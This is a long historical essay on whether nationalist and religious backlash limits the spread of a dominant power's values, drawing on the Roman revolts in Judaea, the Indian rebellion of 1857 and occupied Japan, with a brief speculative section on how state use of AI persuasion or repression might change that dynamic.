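# Nationalist and religious backlash as a limit on the spread of a dominant power's values

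## What does it mean for backlash to limit a dominant power?

Powerful states have often tried to spread their laws, religions and political ideals to other peoples. Many adopted or at least tolerated these, but others organised against them in the name of their nation or faith. Historians and political scientists call this reaction backlash. Rome, Britain and the United States all met it in some places, and scholars still disagree about what triggers it and how much it limits the spread of a dominant power's values.

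In November 1858, a few months after British forces crushed a rebellion across northern India, Queen Victoria addressed her Indian subjects. She professed her own Christianity but disclaimed "the right and the desire to impose our convictions" on any of them, according to a February 1859 newspaper text archived as *India* by Papers Past. The United States took a different approach in Japan after 1945, occupying the country and rebuilding its institutions. *Socialization and hegemonic power* (Ikenberry and Kupchan, 1990) quotes a policy statement showing that the Truman administration wanted the Japanese to develop "a desire for individual liberties" and to study American history and culture. Japanese politicians argued over the reforms, but no uprising followed.

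Britain promised restraint after a revolt, while the United States remade Japan without provoking one. This difference is hard to reconcile with a theory that people push back exactly as hard as a foreign power pushes them. Japan had just lost a total war, which may explain most of the difference, and two cases can't settle much. But they do suggest that "backlash limits dominant powers" combines several claims.

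### The basic terms

A dominant power, or hegemon, is a state strong enough to shape the rules and institutions of many other societies, whether or not it governs them. If it governs them, it may do so directly through its own officials or indirectly through local rulers who keep some authority. Value diffusion is the spread of one society's moral, religious or political standards to others. Force can spread them, but much diffusion happens only through incentives, teaching or imitation.

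Imposition means forcibly changing a society's institutions or practices without its consent. It varies in how much the power changes, how fast, and how close the change comes to what people hold sacred. A small change can still violate something sacred. The Indian rebellion began among soldiers who had heard that the British greased their cartridges with cow and pig fat, as Ingram recounts in *The Queen's Urdu* (2024). A new cartridge was a trivial change to anyone's way of life, but the grease was an offence against religion to Hindus and Muslims.

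Backlash here means organised resistance caused partly by an attempt to spread values or rule. This causal condition excludes some opponents of the dominant power, such as a chieftain who would have fought any rival for his valley, foreign or not.

Two kinds of backlash matter most in the history of empires. Anticolonial nationalism is the demand that a people under foreign rule have a state of its own. Religious revival is a movement to restore or purify a faith, here in response to foreign influence. In the encyclopedia entry *Nativism and Revivalism*, the anthropologist Anthony Wallace distinguishes the wish to bring back a golden age (revivalism) from the wish to purge a society of foreigners or foreign customs (nativism), and observes that many movements combine both. His example is the Ghost Dance of 1890 among the Plains Indians. Its prophet, Wovoka, taught that a catastrophe would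 soon destroy the whites and the Indians who had adopted white ways, and that the faithful would then inherit a restored America together with their ancestors.

### A stricter definition, tried on Khomeini and Nehru

Some political scientists want a much tighter concept. Zürn and Alter (2020), in *Conceptualising backlash politics*, list three elements that a movement must have before it counts as "backlash politics":

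1. a retrograde objective, meaning a return to some earlier social condition;
2. extraordinary goals and tactics, which challenge the dominant ideas about what is legitimate in politics;
3. entry into mainstream public debate.

Backlash movements often also appeal to nostalgia and other emotions, break taboos and reshape institutions. These features make the results harder to predict, but a movement can lack them and still count as backlash. *Introduction. Backlash Politics in Latin America* (Tomazini, Grisa and Le Coq, 2025) adds that the earlier condition that a movement wants to restore may be real or imagined, and that "retrograde" means only that the movement wants to go back, not that it wants a less developed society.

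Ruhollah Khomeini, the cleric who led Iran's 1979 revolution against an American-backed shah, fits well. In a passage that Macmillan reprints for students, he takes the Prophet's own government as the model for Muslims to follow, down to the penalties for theft, and blames imperialists for the idea that religion and politics should be separate. Keddie (1983), in *Iranian Revolutions in Comparative Perspective*, likewise describes orthodox clergy who "propounded a return to Islamic fundamentalism". The goal was extraordinary, and the movement did more than enter public debate, since it took over the state. The Islamic Republic, with its written constitution and elected parliament, arguably resembles nothing in seventh-century Arabia. The words "or imagined" allow for that, but they also let in nearly any movement that talks about its ancestors.

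Jawaharlal Nehru resisted the British Empire without wanting to restore India's old order. He helped lead the movement that ended British rule and became independent India's first prime minister, yet he held that India "must break with much of her past". Mukherjee, who discusses the passage in *Nehru's Word*, complains that critics quote this line without its sequel, in which Nehru denies wanting a complete break. In an extract in *From Nehru's writings*, Nehru recalls coming to India partly "via the West" and being eager to give the country "the garb of modernity", though he also wondered whether he knew it well enough to presume to do so.

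The strict definition of backlash fits Nehru poorly, because the parliamentary republic he wanted had never existed. It can include him only if independence itself counts as a restoration, since Indians had governed themselves before the British came. Jane Mansbridge and Shauna Shames proposed something similar in 2008. As Tomazini and colleagues summarise their view, backlash is a coercive reaction by which a group tries to regain its former capacity to turn its preferences into outcomes. Nehru more or less fits that description, but a definition that includes him only by redescribing his aims isn't very useful.

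The strict definition has other problems outside modern democracies. It assumes a mainstream public debate that a movement can enter, and many conquered peoples had no such debate, or none that the conqueror left open to them. It also assumes ordinary channels, because tactics are extraordinary only by comparison with them. *Backlash Against Rights* (Saffon and Benítez-Jiménez, 2026) adopts an explicit distinction between pushback, which works through established procedures and accepts the authority of the institutions that run them, and backlash, which tries to subvert the procedures or the institutions. The distinction makes sense where people have courts and votes, but a subject of a Roman emperor or a British viceroy had no established procedure for replacing him, so nearly any serious challenge to foreign rule was extraordinary.

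Speyer, in *Backlash*, also criticizes the three-part definition. She finds backlash, so defined, hard to distinguish from what scholars already call norm contestation, and proposes instead that backlash is resistance by members of a group to the group's own institutions and their fundamental norms. That definition may suit a state that turns against an international court it once joined. It is harder to apply to empires, because whether the conquered belonged to the same community as their conquerors was often itself in dispute.

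All of this favours the broader definition, under which Khomeini and Nehru both count. But Zürn and Alter have a point when they insist on the backward-looking aim because backlash would otherwise be indistinguishable from much other political conflict. In *Theorizing Backlash Politics* (2020), their concluding article to the same journal issue, they again treat backlash as a distinct kind of politics. The broader definition distinguishes backlash by its cause, which is harder to establish than a movement's stated aims. Establishing the cause takes evidence about timing, about the grievances people voiced when they joined, and about similar places where the dominant power did less. The broader definition keeps Saffon and Benítez-Jiménez's distinction between the reaction and its success, so a movement that fails completely may still be backlash.

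### Rule, practice and conviction

Backlash can limit a dominant power in three ways. It can end foreign rule, keep people from adopting foreign practices such as laws, schools, dress or forms of government, or protect what people privately believe to be true and right. Success in one of these ways is little evidence of success in the others.

Wallace's entry describes the Manus, a coastal people living near New Guinea under Australian administration. After the Second World War they followed a leader named Paliau in demanding more control over their own affairs than either Japan or Australia had allowed them. They also dropped many of their traditional beliefs and rituals, and reorganised their villages, economy and family life to join the modern world. They resisted foreign rule but largely embraced foreign practices. Followers of several of the Melanesian movements known as cargo cults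 likewise expected the whites to be driven out, but most of the "cargo" they awaited was European goods.

British India after 1858 shows a dominant power giving ground on conviction while keeping the other two. Queen Victoria promised not to interfere with belief or worship. Within three years, Ingram notes, the British had abolished what remained of Islamic criminal law in India. They saw no contradiction because they considered criminal law the state's business and religion a private matter. A revolt had won a limit on what the British could impose, but the British decided what that limit covered, and many Muslims would have drawn the line elsewhere.

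Practice and conviction are the hardest pair to tell apart. Ikenberry and Kupchan use the sociologist Michael Mann's distinction between pragmatic acceptance, in which people comply because they see no realistic alternative, and normative acceptance, in which they have absorbed the rulers' moral expectations and regard the arrangement as legitimate. The two can look identical from the outside for decades. Ikenberry and Kupchan note that the Indian rebellion of 1857 greatly surprised the British.

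Ikenberry and Kupchan's main argument is that hegemons do sometimes change what people believe, at least among elites. They call the process socialization, in which leaders of weaker states come to embrace the hegemon's ideals as their own. They suggest that it happens mostly after wars and political crises, when old ruling coalitions have broken up, that it depends on how receptive elites are rather than the wider public, and that it usually follows coercion. If they are right about coercion, using force doesn't rule out some real conversion later. However, they offer their case studies only as "plausibility probes", and an elite is a small part of a society. A dominant power can win over local notables with status, office or citizenship (co-optation) without much changing what everyone else believes.

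### The proportionality hypothesis

The proportionality hypothesis is that more imposition produces correspondingly more resistance. Isaiah Berlin, the philosopher and historian of ideas, described something close to it in *Two Concepts of Nationalism*, an interview with Gardels (1991). He compared a wounded national spirit to a twig forced down hard, which "lashes back with fury" when released. Mansbridge and Shames make a related claim about social reform, that going "so far and so fast" often provokes an intense reaction.

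Confirming the hypothesis would not show that backlash caps what a dominant power can achieve. In a simple model, each unit of imposition wins *a* units of adoption and provokes resistance that undoes *k* of them, so a power that imposes an amount *I* ends up with (*a* − *k*) × *I* units of adoption. As long as *a* is larger than *k*, pushing harder always gains something, and proportional backlash only makes the gains smaller. Backlash creates a ceiling only if it cancels the gains outright or grows faster than the imposition does.

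The clearest evidence against the claim that backlash limits the spread of a dominant power's values would be a case where the power imposed its values heavily and met little resistance. Fear would also have to be ruled out as the explanation. Occupied Japan may be such a case.

Strong resistance to slight imposition would also count, as would resistance that comes before any imposition. Tomazini and colleagues collect modern examples from domestic politics. Opposition to the United Nations' 2030 development agenda grew in Guatemala and Brazil before the agenda had changed much in either country, and Omar Encarnación has observed that in Latin America a backlash against gay rights can occur where there are no gay rights. Berlin's favourite example was German nationalism, which he traced to the seventeenth century, when Germans first imitated the French and then, stung by French condescension,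 began to ask why they should. On his account, French contempt was enough to provoke the reaction, without anyone rewriting German law.

Resistance might also have causes other than imposition, and so grow even when no empire has become harsher. Berlin suspected that Japan's defeat of Russia in the war that began in 1904 gave an "electric shock" to Indians and Africans by showing that an Asian nation could beat a European power. Wallace, reviewing theories of revivalist movements, thinks that pressure from a foreign culture explains only some of them, because peoples under such pressure have also responded with sober political organisation or by adopting the foreign culture wholesale. He prefers to explain the movements by the gap between the life people can imagine and the life they have, and thinks a good deal also depends on the prophet's personality.

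Very severe imposition might produce less resistance than moderate imposition. Wallace notes that extreme deprivation, as in concentration camps, can lead to apathy. In the literature he surveyed, the one major culture area without widespread movements of this kind was Aboriginal Australia and Tasmania, where settlers had dispossessed the inhabitants about as thoroughly as anywhere. This is only one region, and anthropologists may have missed movements there. Still, people cannot organise without some surviving institutions.

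Twelve years before the interview, Berlin (1979) wrote that the wounds one society inflicts on another have not always led to a national response, and that such a response also requires "a new vision of life" for people to gather around. He therefore did not hold the simple version of the hypothesis. The essay also recalls an older, more hopeful belief that oppression caused nationalism and that nationalism would vanish when oppression ended. By 1919 the principle of national self-government seemed to have won general acceptance, yet nationalism persisted.

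All of this is hard to test against history. A province may be quiet because its people are content or because they are terrified. Dominant powers that expect trouble often hold back, as Britain did over religion after 1858, so the places most prone to revolt may have received the lightest treatment. That would make a real link between imposition and resistance look weaker than it is. Judging how severe an imposition was by how angry it made people also makes the hypothesis true by definition.

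### Why the question arises for AI

Past empires relied on governors, missionaries, schoolteachers, police and informers, who were too few to talk with or watch everyone they governed. A state with far stronger artificial intelligence than its rivals might escape that constraint. It might win the consent that earlier powers had to do without through AI persuasion, which means changing people's attitudes or behaviour through conversation with an AI system or text written by one. Or it might keep resentment from becoming organised through AI-powered repression, which means using AI to identify, monitor, censor or punish opponents. In either case, backlash might no longer limit a dominant power as it limited Rome or Britain. But backlash might also become a stronger limit, if people came to see a foreign machine's attempts to change their beliefs as one more thing to resist. Berlin told Gardels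 that Stalin kept nationalism down in the Soviet Union but didn't kill it, and that it came back once the pressure lifted. A state with better tools might be able to keep up the pressure for much longer, or might persuade people to stop minding it.

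## Why did most Roman provinces stop rebelling while Judaea did not?

By the end of the first century CE, Rome ruled the whole Mediterranean coast and much of north-western Europe. Many of the peoples it conquered rebelled within a few decades, but most then stopped. According to PaleoJudaica's *Review of Goldsworthy Pax Romana* (2017), the historian Adrian Goldsworthy points out that separatist rebellion had all but ceased by the second century. The Jews kept rebelling for longer, in 66–73, 115–117 and 132–135, the last time more than a century after Rome had made Judaea a province. Rome counted and taxed its subjects nearly everywhere, so how much it demanded doesn't obviously explain which peoples kept rebelling.

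### Dyson's model

In the 1970s the classicist Stephen Dyson compared revolts across the Roman provinces and concluded that they tended to follow the same course. *Native Insurgency in the Western Roman Empire* sets out his model and compares it with the ancient accounts. Early contact with Rome was often welcome, because it brought native rulers luxury goods and support against their neighbours. Trouble usually came some years after conquest, when Rome introduced taxes, conscription and a bureaucracy, often run by corrupt officials. By then a new generation had grown up that knew nothing of the early benefits. A charismatic leader, typically from the half-Romanised elite, who knew the Romans well, would organise the discontented. The rebels also needed an opening, such as a civil war or a garrison that had left to fight elsewhere.

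Arminius, a Germanic nobleman, had served Rome as a cavalryman and held equestrian rank, just below the senators. In 9 CE he destroyed the army of the Roman governor, Varus, and Rome permanently lost control of the territory. Cassius Dio, a Roman senator writing about two centuries later, blamed Varus for rushing the Germans, who had been calm while they took up Roman customs gradually and voluntarily. If Dio was right, how quickly a power imposes its customs can matter more than how much it imposes.

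Boudica's revolt in Britain, in 60 or 61 CE, began almost twenty years after the conquest. Her husband Prasutagus, king of the Iceni, was an ally of Rome. He named his two daughters and the emperor Nero as his heirs, hoping to preserve the kingdom. After his death, according to the Roman historian Tacitus, Romans flogged Boudica, raped her daughters and confiscated the estates of Icenian nobles. Retired soldiers at Camulodunum, now Colchester, were driving the neighbouring Trinovantes off their land. The town's temple to the emperor Claudius cost the British elite a lot of money, and some may have borrowed from the philosopher Seneca to pay for it. Dio reports that Seneca suddenly called in loans of forty million sesterces.

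Dyson calls the underlying strain rapid acculturation, but most of these grievances concern theft and violence. Only the temple clearly involves Roman beliefs, and the historian Gil Gambash thinks it merely inflamed people whom the Romans had already plundered. He also observes that the veterans' colony at what is now Cologne did not alienate the neighbouring Ubii, who stayed loyal. Boudica's revolt is therefore decent evidence that people resist conquerors who rob them, but weaker evidence about whether they resist a conqueror's values.

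The model's emphasis on leaders also needs some qualification. It fits the Batavian revolt of 69–70, led by Julius Civilis, a Roman citizen with twenty-five years in the army, and the long revolt in North Africa led by Tacfarinas, a deserter from Rome's auxiliary troops. But in Gaul in 52 BCE, the Carnutes massacred Roman traders before Vercingetorix had taken command. The Britons kept fighting after Boudica died, and stopped only when Rome replaced a vindictive governor.

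### The victors' version

Nearly all of these stories come from Romans, or from provincials writing for Roman readers. Kreiner's Chicago dissertation, *Win, Lose, or Draw* (2020), credits the historians Greg Woolf and Myles Lavan with showing how much literary conventions and writers' agendas shape accounts of revolts. Dio, for example, gives Boudica a speech that mentions Nitocris, an Egyptian queen she had almost certainly never heard of. Herz (2025), reviewing the essay collection *Unrest in the Roman Empire*, writes that authors in every tradition under Roman rule, including Jewish and Greek ones, had strong incentives to describe conflicts in terms the winners would accept.

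The way Roman authors explained revolts matters a good deal for Dyson's model. Another review of the same collection, *Unrest in the Roman Empire* (2026), explains that they habitually blamed the vices of a few bad men, especially governors. This let them concede that provincials had legitimate grievances without suggesting that the empire itself needed reform. Dio's story about Varus is that sort of explanation. It may still be true, but it is weaker evidence about the pace of change than it first appears. Rebels who had served Rome may likewise be prominent partly because they were the ones whose names Romans knew.

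### Fifty years

Kreiner's dissertation starts from the observation that mass resistance was largely confined to the first fifty years of Roman rule over a region, a pattern that is harder to attribute to literary convention. Rome went on holding censuses, collecting taxes and conscripting soldiers long after that. Kreiner argues that if these institutions had caused revolts by themselves, there would have been many more revolts, and revolts would have continued for as long as the institutions did.

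The census, which registered people and property so that Rome could tax them, is the best test because ancient writers blamed it for several uprisings. Kreiner examines mass resistance to it in Gaul in 13/12 BCE, Judaea in 6 CE, and Rough Cilicia, a mountainous part of what is now southern Turkey, in about 36 CE. People elsewhere submitted to much the same procedure, but in these three places Rome or its local ally lacked firm control, either because the region was unstable or because the officials came too soon after the conquest.

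In the early years of its rule, Rome also sometimes put army officers in charge of communities it distrusted, and Kreiner suggests their presence helps explain the revolt of the Frisians in 28 CE. Many of the eleven protests and revolts over taxation that the dissertation covers happened in wartime, when armies were taking recruits and supplies from people who already owed regular taxes.

This is a good argument that a census wasn't enough to start a revolt, but it doesn't show that people revolted regardless of how much Rome demanded. If the early decades brought heavier burdens, as Kreiner argues, then the decline in revolts partly followed a decline in what Rome took, much as the proportionality hypothesis predicts. The timing would also fit if people got used to Roman government, or if those most willing to fight died in the first revolts.

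Some of the later quiet may also reflect a change in how Roman writers described revolts. Lavan finds that writers of the first century BCE and the first two centuries CE treated provincial revolts as wars against foreigners, and that only in the late second century did they begin to describe them more systematically as crimes. Velleius Paterculus, who lived through the revolt of Tacfarinas, called it the African war, while Aurelius Victor, writing in the fourth century, called it banditry. Eberle and Lavan, who edited *Unrest in the Roman Empire* (2025), stress that revolts, protests and piracy remained common in an empire that claimed to have brought peace. Still, relabelling can't easily hide a war as large as Boudica's, and large revolts aimed at leaving the empire do seem to have become rare.

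### Why were there no independence movements?

Miles (1990), in *Roman and Modern Imperialism*, asks why movements for national independence helped to break up the modern empires but never troubled Rome. He counts the nationalism and rebellions of colonised peoples among the decisive reasons the modern empires fell. The colonised were typically the first to call for independence, though he concedes that rulers sometimes gave up colonies out of idealism or to save money. He complains that historians who admired Rome's longevity had given little thought to why nothing similar happened there.

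Most provinces probably stopped rebelling in large part because Rome co-opted their elites. In an interview with History Hit, the classicist Mary Beard says that Rome had very few officials on the ground and largely left people alone, and that the British Empire "looks overstaffed by comparison". Local elites did much of the governing, and Rome rewarded them, often with citizenship. In 212 the emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to nearly all free inhabitants of the empire. *Longterm Evolution of Roman Power* describes Roman rule as domination by a gradually expanding group of people who called themselves Romans. The people best placed to lead a province out of the empire increasingly belonged to that group. Some fourth-century authors even portrayed provincial rebels as defenders of Rome's republican principles against a tyrant.

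Co-optation could fail badly. Rome gave Arminius and Civilis rank or citizenship, along with military experience that they later used against it. Co-optation seems to have worked better when it covered a whole local upper class rather than a few individuals, and only as long as Rome kept its side of the bargain, which it did not do with Prasutagus's family.

A second reason is probably that Rome's subjects had no theory of nationalism to borrow. Colonial subjects in the twentieth century could point to a world of nation-states and demand one of their own, often in their rulers' political language. A Gaul in the second century knew of cities, tribes, kingdoms and one enormous empire. Co-optation explains why provincial elites didn't want to leave the empire, but even someone who did would have struggled to say what should replace it.

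Miles's contrast looks weakest in Judaea. The rebels of 132 struck coins with the legend "for the freedom of Jerusalem", and their leader called himself prince of Israel. Their cause comes close to anticolonial nationalism, though without the modern theory behind it.

### Three revolts

Rome annexed Judaea in 6 CE, so the first great revolt broke out sixty years into its rule and the last after 126 years, both outside Kreiner's fifty-year window. Popović (2011), in *The Jewish Revolt against Rome*, describes the war of 66–73 as one of the best-documented provincial revolts of the early empire. Judaea may therefore look more exceptional than it was, because the Jewish historian Josephus wrote about it at such length. But three comparable wars elsewhere would probably not have gone unrecorded.

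The Jews were divided during the first war. Schäfer notes in *Hadrian's Policy in Judaea and the Bar Kokhba Revolt* that most of the inhabitants of Sepphoris, the capital of Galilee, supported Rome, and that Josephus, then a rebel commander, had to subdue the city by force. Tiberias surrendered without a fight. In 70 the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem, then stationed a legion in the ruined city and imposed a special tax on Jews.

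The revolt of 115–117 started among Jews in Egypt and Cyrene, in modern Libya, and spread to Cyprus and Mesopotamia. The emperor Trajan was away fighting Parthia, the kind of opportunity that Dyson's model predicts. Schäfer finds no positive evidence that Judaea itself took part. Rome put down the Mesopotamian revolt with extreme brutality, and the war devastated Jewish communities in Egypt and Libya.

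Simeon ben Kosiba, whose supporters called him Bar Kokhba, "son of the star", led the last revolt. Cassius Dio, in the translation that Schiffman reprints in *The Bar Kokhba Revolt*, says that Jewish smiths prepared for it by making poor weapons for the Roman army, so that the Romans would reject them and the Jews could keep them. The rebels waited until the emperor Hadrian had left the region, and then fought from hilltops and tunnels. Archaeologists have found more than 460 underground hiding complexes in the district of Judaea, most of which they date to this war.

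### What was different about Judaea?

Before 66, Rome had treated the Jews no worse than other provincials, and in some respects better. David Breeze, reviewing Gambash's book on provincial revolts for Classics for All, notes that they had special religious privileges and were exempt from military service. He suspects that these privileges fed the conflict, because the Jews guarded them jealously and asked for more until the Romans lost patience. A Roman governor would have explained the conflict in much the same way. Still, the exemptions are hard to reconcile with the idea that resistance simply follows from imposition.

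They also point to what made Judaea hard to govern. A Gaul could worship Jupiter or the emperor alongside his own gods. Jewish scripture forbade this, so an honour to the emperor that other provincials resented mainly for its cost could be sacrilege in Jerusalem. The emperor Gaius (Caligula) ordered his officials to put his statue in the Temple, which no Jewish leader could accept. The Temple also gave the Jews a single centre and a priesthood with its own authority. The Jews had once won a kingdom from the Seleucids, the Greek dynasty that ruled Syria, so they knew that a revolt could succeed. And because Jews lived all over the eastern Mediterranean, a war could spread across several provinces.

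Religion can't be the whole explanation, though. Galilee was just as Jewish as the district of Judaea, yet it mostly stayed out of the last war. Jews had also lived for sixty years before that war beside a legion that camped in the ruins of Jerusalem, held pagan rites there and had a boar as its emblem. The revolts ended after 135 even though Judaism continued.

Historians disagree about how Rome treated the Jewish elite in the years before the last revolt. Benjamin Isaac and Aharon Oppenheimer argued that Hadrian took power in Tiberias and Sepphoris from Jewish notables and gave it to pagans, which would have undone Rome's co-optation of the local elite. Their main evidence is that the cities began to strike pagan coins. Schäfer replies that there is no evidence that the inhabitants objected, and Oppenheimer himself had earlier suggested that some leading Jews were pleased.

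Schäfer's own theory is that many Jews had already willingly adopted Greek and Roman ways, and that this helped provoke the revolt. He cites a Jewish oracle that praises Hadrian warmly, and a Jewish soldier from Caesarea who apparently joined the Roman army at about the time the war began. He also relies on a rabbinic text which says that many men who had stretched their foreskins to hide their circumcision had themselves circumcised again in Bar Kokhba's time. In his view, pious country people led by priests saw city Jews drifting towards Greek and Roman ways, and came to think that only a revolt could stop it. The evidence is thin, and he does not claim that rivalry among Jews caused the war by itself.

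### Did Hadrian ban circumcision before the revolt or after it?

The traditional explanation, which is much simpler, is that a ban on circumcision caused the revolt. Its only Greek or Latin source is one sentence in the *Historia Augusta*, a collection of imperial biographies, which says that the Jews went to war because they were forbidden to mutilate their genitals. Roux, in *Historia Augusta, Life of Hadrian XIV.2*, explains that most scholars now attribute the collection to one author of the late fourth or early fifth century, who posed as six earlier writers and invented some of his sources. The collection also mocks the Jews elsewhere, and its wording about the ban makes the war sound absurd.

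Those who believe in an earlier ban have other evidence. Hadrian made castration punishable as murder, and the legal historian Alfredo Rabello argues that the ruling's word for cutting also covers circumcision. The next emperor, Antoninus Pius, ruled that Jews might circumcise their own sons but nobody else, which seems to imply that someone had previously stopped them. The Posen Library's *The Bar Kokhba Revolt and Its Aftermath* still treats it as a fact that the ban existed and contributed to the revolt.

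Oppenheimer reread the rabbinic passages and concluded that the ban on circumcision was part of the repression that followed the Bar Kokhba revolt. Roux adds that a ban covering every Jew in the empire would not explain why only Judaea rebelled. Egyptians and Arabs also practised circumcision, as Rabello notes in *The Ban on Circumcision as a Cause of Bar Kokhba's Rebellion* (2014), so they would have had reason to object too. Joseph Mélèze-Modrzejewski dates the ban to 119 or 120 and still considers it an indirect cause, but that date puts it some twelve years before the revolt.

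Abusch (2003), in *Negotiating Difference*, goes further and denies that Hadrian ever banned circumcision. Latin had an ordinary word for circumcision, and Hadrian's ruling doesn't use it. A governor who sought clarification asked whether crushing the testicles counted as castration, so he evidently thought the law covered only castration. Abusch explains the ruling of Antoninus Pius as part of a growing body of law that protected slaves from mutilation. But he allows that Tineius Rufus, the governor of Judaea, may have punished Jewish practices on his own authority during the war. That seems the simplest reading, because it explains the rabbis' memories of persecution without assuming a lost imperial law, but Roux describes scholars as very divided on the question.

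The revolt's value as evidence of backlash depends on whether and when Hadrian imposed the ban. If the ban came first, he attacked something sacred and one of the largest revolts in Roman history followed, which would strongly support the idea that severe imposition provokes severe resistance. If the ban came afterwards, it was a punishment and shows only that Rome repressed people who had rebelled. If there was no ban, the argument that imposition caused the revolt needs other evidence.

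The usual alternative explanation for the revolt is Hadrian's decision to refound Jerusalem as a Roman colony, Aelia Capitolina, with a temple to Jupiter. Dio says that this started the war, but the timing is again disputed. The Christian historian Eusebius, as scholars usually read him, puts the colony after the revolt. Almagor (2019), in *Jerusalem and the Bar Kokhba Revolt Again*, argues that Dio arranged this part of his history by theme, so the order of his account is weak evidence for the order of events. Excavators found a coin of the new colony in a cave together with rebel coins, but the rebel coins may be as late as 135 or 136, so the find does not establish that the colony came before the revolt. Almagor thinks that Hadrian may have decided on a colony in about 130 and settled its name and character only near the end of the war. Schäfer reports that most scholars date the decision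 to Hadrian's visit in 130. Dio's explanation is therefore better supported than the circumcision ban, but the evidence is still too uncertain to make the revolt a clear test of backlash against Roman values.

### The cost, and what survived it

Dio writes that the Romans razed 985 villages and 50 outposts and killed 580,000 men in raids and battles, while famine, disease and fire killed more than anyone could count. Many historians have doubted this, and Menahem Mor thinks Dio exaggerated to excuse heavy Roman losses. The Posen Library's *Historical Summary of the Revolt* points out that the death toll would exceed half of Judaea's largest plausible population, but also that the Romans razed every Judaean village of the period that archaeologists have excavated so far.

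Raviv and Ben David (2021) defend Dio's numbers in *Cassius Dio's figures for the demographic consequences of the Bar Kokhba War*. They counted securely dated sites in the hills north of Jerusalem and added an allowance for modern villages built on ancient ones, which gave 170 to 220 settlements. The area is about a sixth of the Jewish district of Judaea, so they multiplied by six to estimate 1,020 to 1,320 for the whole district. The district also had about 800 villages under the Ottomans, when settlement seems to have been sparser. Of 131 sites in the northern hills with pottery from the decades before the revolt's end, 93 show no sign of settlement afterwards.

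This makes the figure of 985 villages believable, but the figure of 580,000 deaths is harder to accept. Raviv and Ben David put the district's population at 500,000 to 650,000, so the toll is possible only if nearly everyone there died or many victims came from other regions. They take it to cover all Jewish victims, including civilians, but Dio says that this many were killed in fighting and that nobody could count the rest. Even a much lower toll would have made the revolt a catastrophe for those who joined it. The revolt did not end Roman rule, and according to Christian writers, Rome barred Jews from Jerusalem and the country around it.

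Jewish religious practice survived the war. The rabbis remembered martyrs, including a man who explains on his way to execution that he circumcised his son. The Posen Library, which prints this tradition in *Hadrian's Prohibition of Circumcision*, calls such memories embellished. But within a few years of Hadrian's death in 138, Roman law explicitly allowed Jews to circumcise their sons. It is impossible to say whether the revolt led Rome to leave the practice alone, especially if Abusch is right that the ruling came out of slave law.

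After the last revolt, Jewish settlement all but disappeared in the district that had fought it, and Jewish learning recovered mainly in Galilee, which had largely stayed out. Archaeological surveys of Galilee's eastern lowlands suggest that settlement there peaked between 136 and 250. During the same period, rabbis in Galilee compiled the Mishnah, the founding collection of rabbinic law. Herz describes Natalie Dohrmann's study of how the rabbis used legal reasoning to accommodate Jewish practice to Roman power.

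## How did British rule provoke religious revival and nationalism?

British India offers better evidence about backlash than Judaea does, because historians can date the laws that rebels complained about in 1857 and read the rebels' proclamations.

Until 1858 the East India Company, a trading company supervised by the British Parliament, governed much of the subcontinent. Its three armies, named after Bengal, Madras and Bombay, were made up mostly of Indian soldiers, known as sepoys.

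### The mutiny at Meerut

In early 1857 the Company started training the Bengal Army on a new rifle. Soldiers had to bite open greased paper cartridges to load it, and whole regiments refused the loading drill because of a rumour that the grease contained cow and pig fat. Wagner (2017), in *Rumours and Rebels*, points out that the army never issued greased cartridges to the sepoys (Indian soldiers), although some of them had apparently handled an earlier test batch from England that was greased with beef and pork tallow.

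Pinch (2025), in *A madness ate into all the Army*, asks why the protest turned violent at Meerut, a garrison town near Delhi. Eighty-five cavalrymen there refused the drill in late April. On 9 May the army ceremonially stripped them of their uniforms, put them in irons and marched them to prison, as it had done with many other men that year. The next day their comrades began killing British officers. A British official reported in 1858 that women of the bazaar had taunted the soldiers for letting their friends be put in irons. Later writers gave this story great weight, and the evidence about who the women were varies, but Pinch takes it seriously. If the story is true, the men refused the drill because they feared for their religion, and the protest turned violent because their comrades had been shamed.

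The mutineers freed the prisoners, went to Delhi and proclaimed Bahadur Shah, a Mughal emperor living on a British pension, as their ruler. Joshi reports in *1857; or, Can the Indian 'Mutiny' Be Fixed?* that over 100,000 of the Bengal Army's roughly 139,000 sepoys rebelled. Townspeople and villagers across much of northern India joined them, attacking police stations and tax offices and burning moneylenders' accounts. British relief forces burned villages and hanged people without trial, and by June 1858 they had retaken the main towns.

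### What the rebels thought Britain was doing

Sayyid Ahmad Khan's *The Causes of the Indian Revolt*, written in 1858, is one of the fullest Indian accounts from the time. Khan was a Muslim judge in the Company's service who stayed loyal, and he wanted the British to govern better, so he had reasons to stress mistakes they could correct. He wrote that nearly everyone believed the government meant to convert them to Christianity.

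Khan describes what people took as evidence that the British meant to convert them to Christianity. An act of 1850 protected the inheritance of people who changed religion. Khan thought that only converts to Christianity could benefit, since Hinduism took no converts and Islam forbade its converts to inherit from people of another faith. An act of 1856 allowed Hindu widows to remarry. Missionaries insulted other religions at markets and fairs, and in some districts policemen accompanied them. In 1855, a Mr Edmond of Calcutta sent officials a letter arguing that the railway and the telegraph had made India one country, so it should now have one faith. Khan writes that people were "blinded with fear".

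He was also sure that the government had no such plan. The two acts were fairly modest, and nobody was forcing widows to marry. People were resisting a huge imposition they had inferred from several small ones, and some rebel leaders exaggerated it further. In one notice in *Proclamations of Nana Sahib during 1857*, Nana Sahib, the Maratha nobleman who led the revolt at Kanpur, alleged that the Company's council had agreed to let seven or eight thousand English soldiers and 50,000 Indian ones die if necessary to make all Indians Christian.

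Khan also gives much weight to land. The government had cancelled old tax exemptions and made landlords sell their estates to pay arrears. In 1856 the Company annexed Awadh, a large kingdom on the Ganges plain and the home of more than 40,000 Bengal sepoys. Khan doubts that the annexation caused the general revolt, because the great princes, whom it should have alarmed most, stayed out. But he thinks that taking villages from Awadh's great landholders was a main cause of the revolt there.

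Financial loss can't fully explain even that revolt. Joshi cites the historian Rudrangshu Mukherjee's finding that landholders who had gained under the British joined it alongside those who had lost. Mukherjee's thesis, *The Rebellion in Awadh, 1857-58*, describes how the rebels used religion to rally support and tried to restore the traditional world.

It may be a mistake to separate economic grievances from religious ones. According to Khan, many people thought the government was impoverishing them on purpose so that they would accept Christianity in return for jobs.

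### Why the Madras and Bombay armies mostly stayed loyal

David (2001), in *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny*, argues that the sepoys' real complaints were poor pay, slow promotion and British officers who took little interest in them. He thinks that the ringleaders hoped a restored Indian ruler would employ them on better terms, and that they used the cartridges to win over the other sepoys. His best evidence is a comparison of the three armies. The Bengal Army recruited mainly in Hindustan, then the name for the Ganges plain above Bengal, and the other two took varying numbers of men from the same region.

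| Troops | Share of men from Hindustan (1858) | Regiments showing disaffection in 1857 |
|---|---|---|
| Madras infantry | 4.7% | 1 of 52 |
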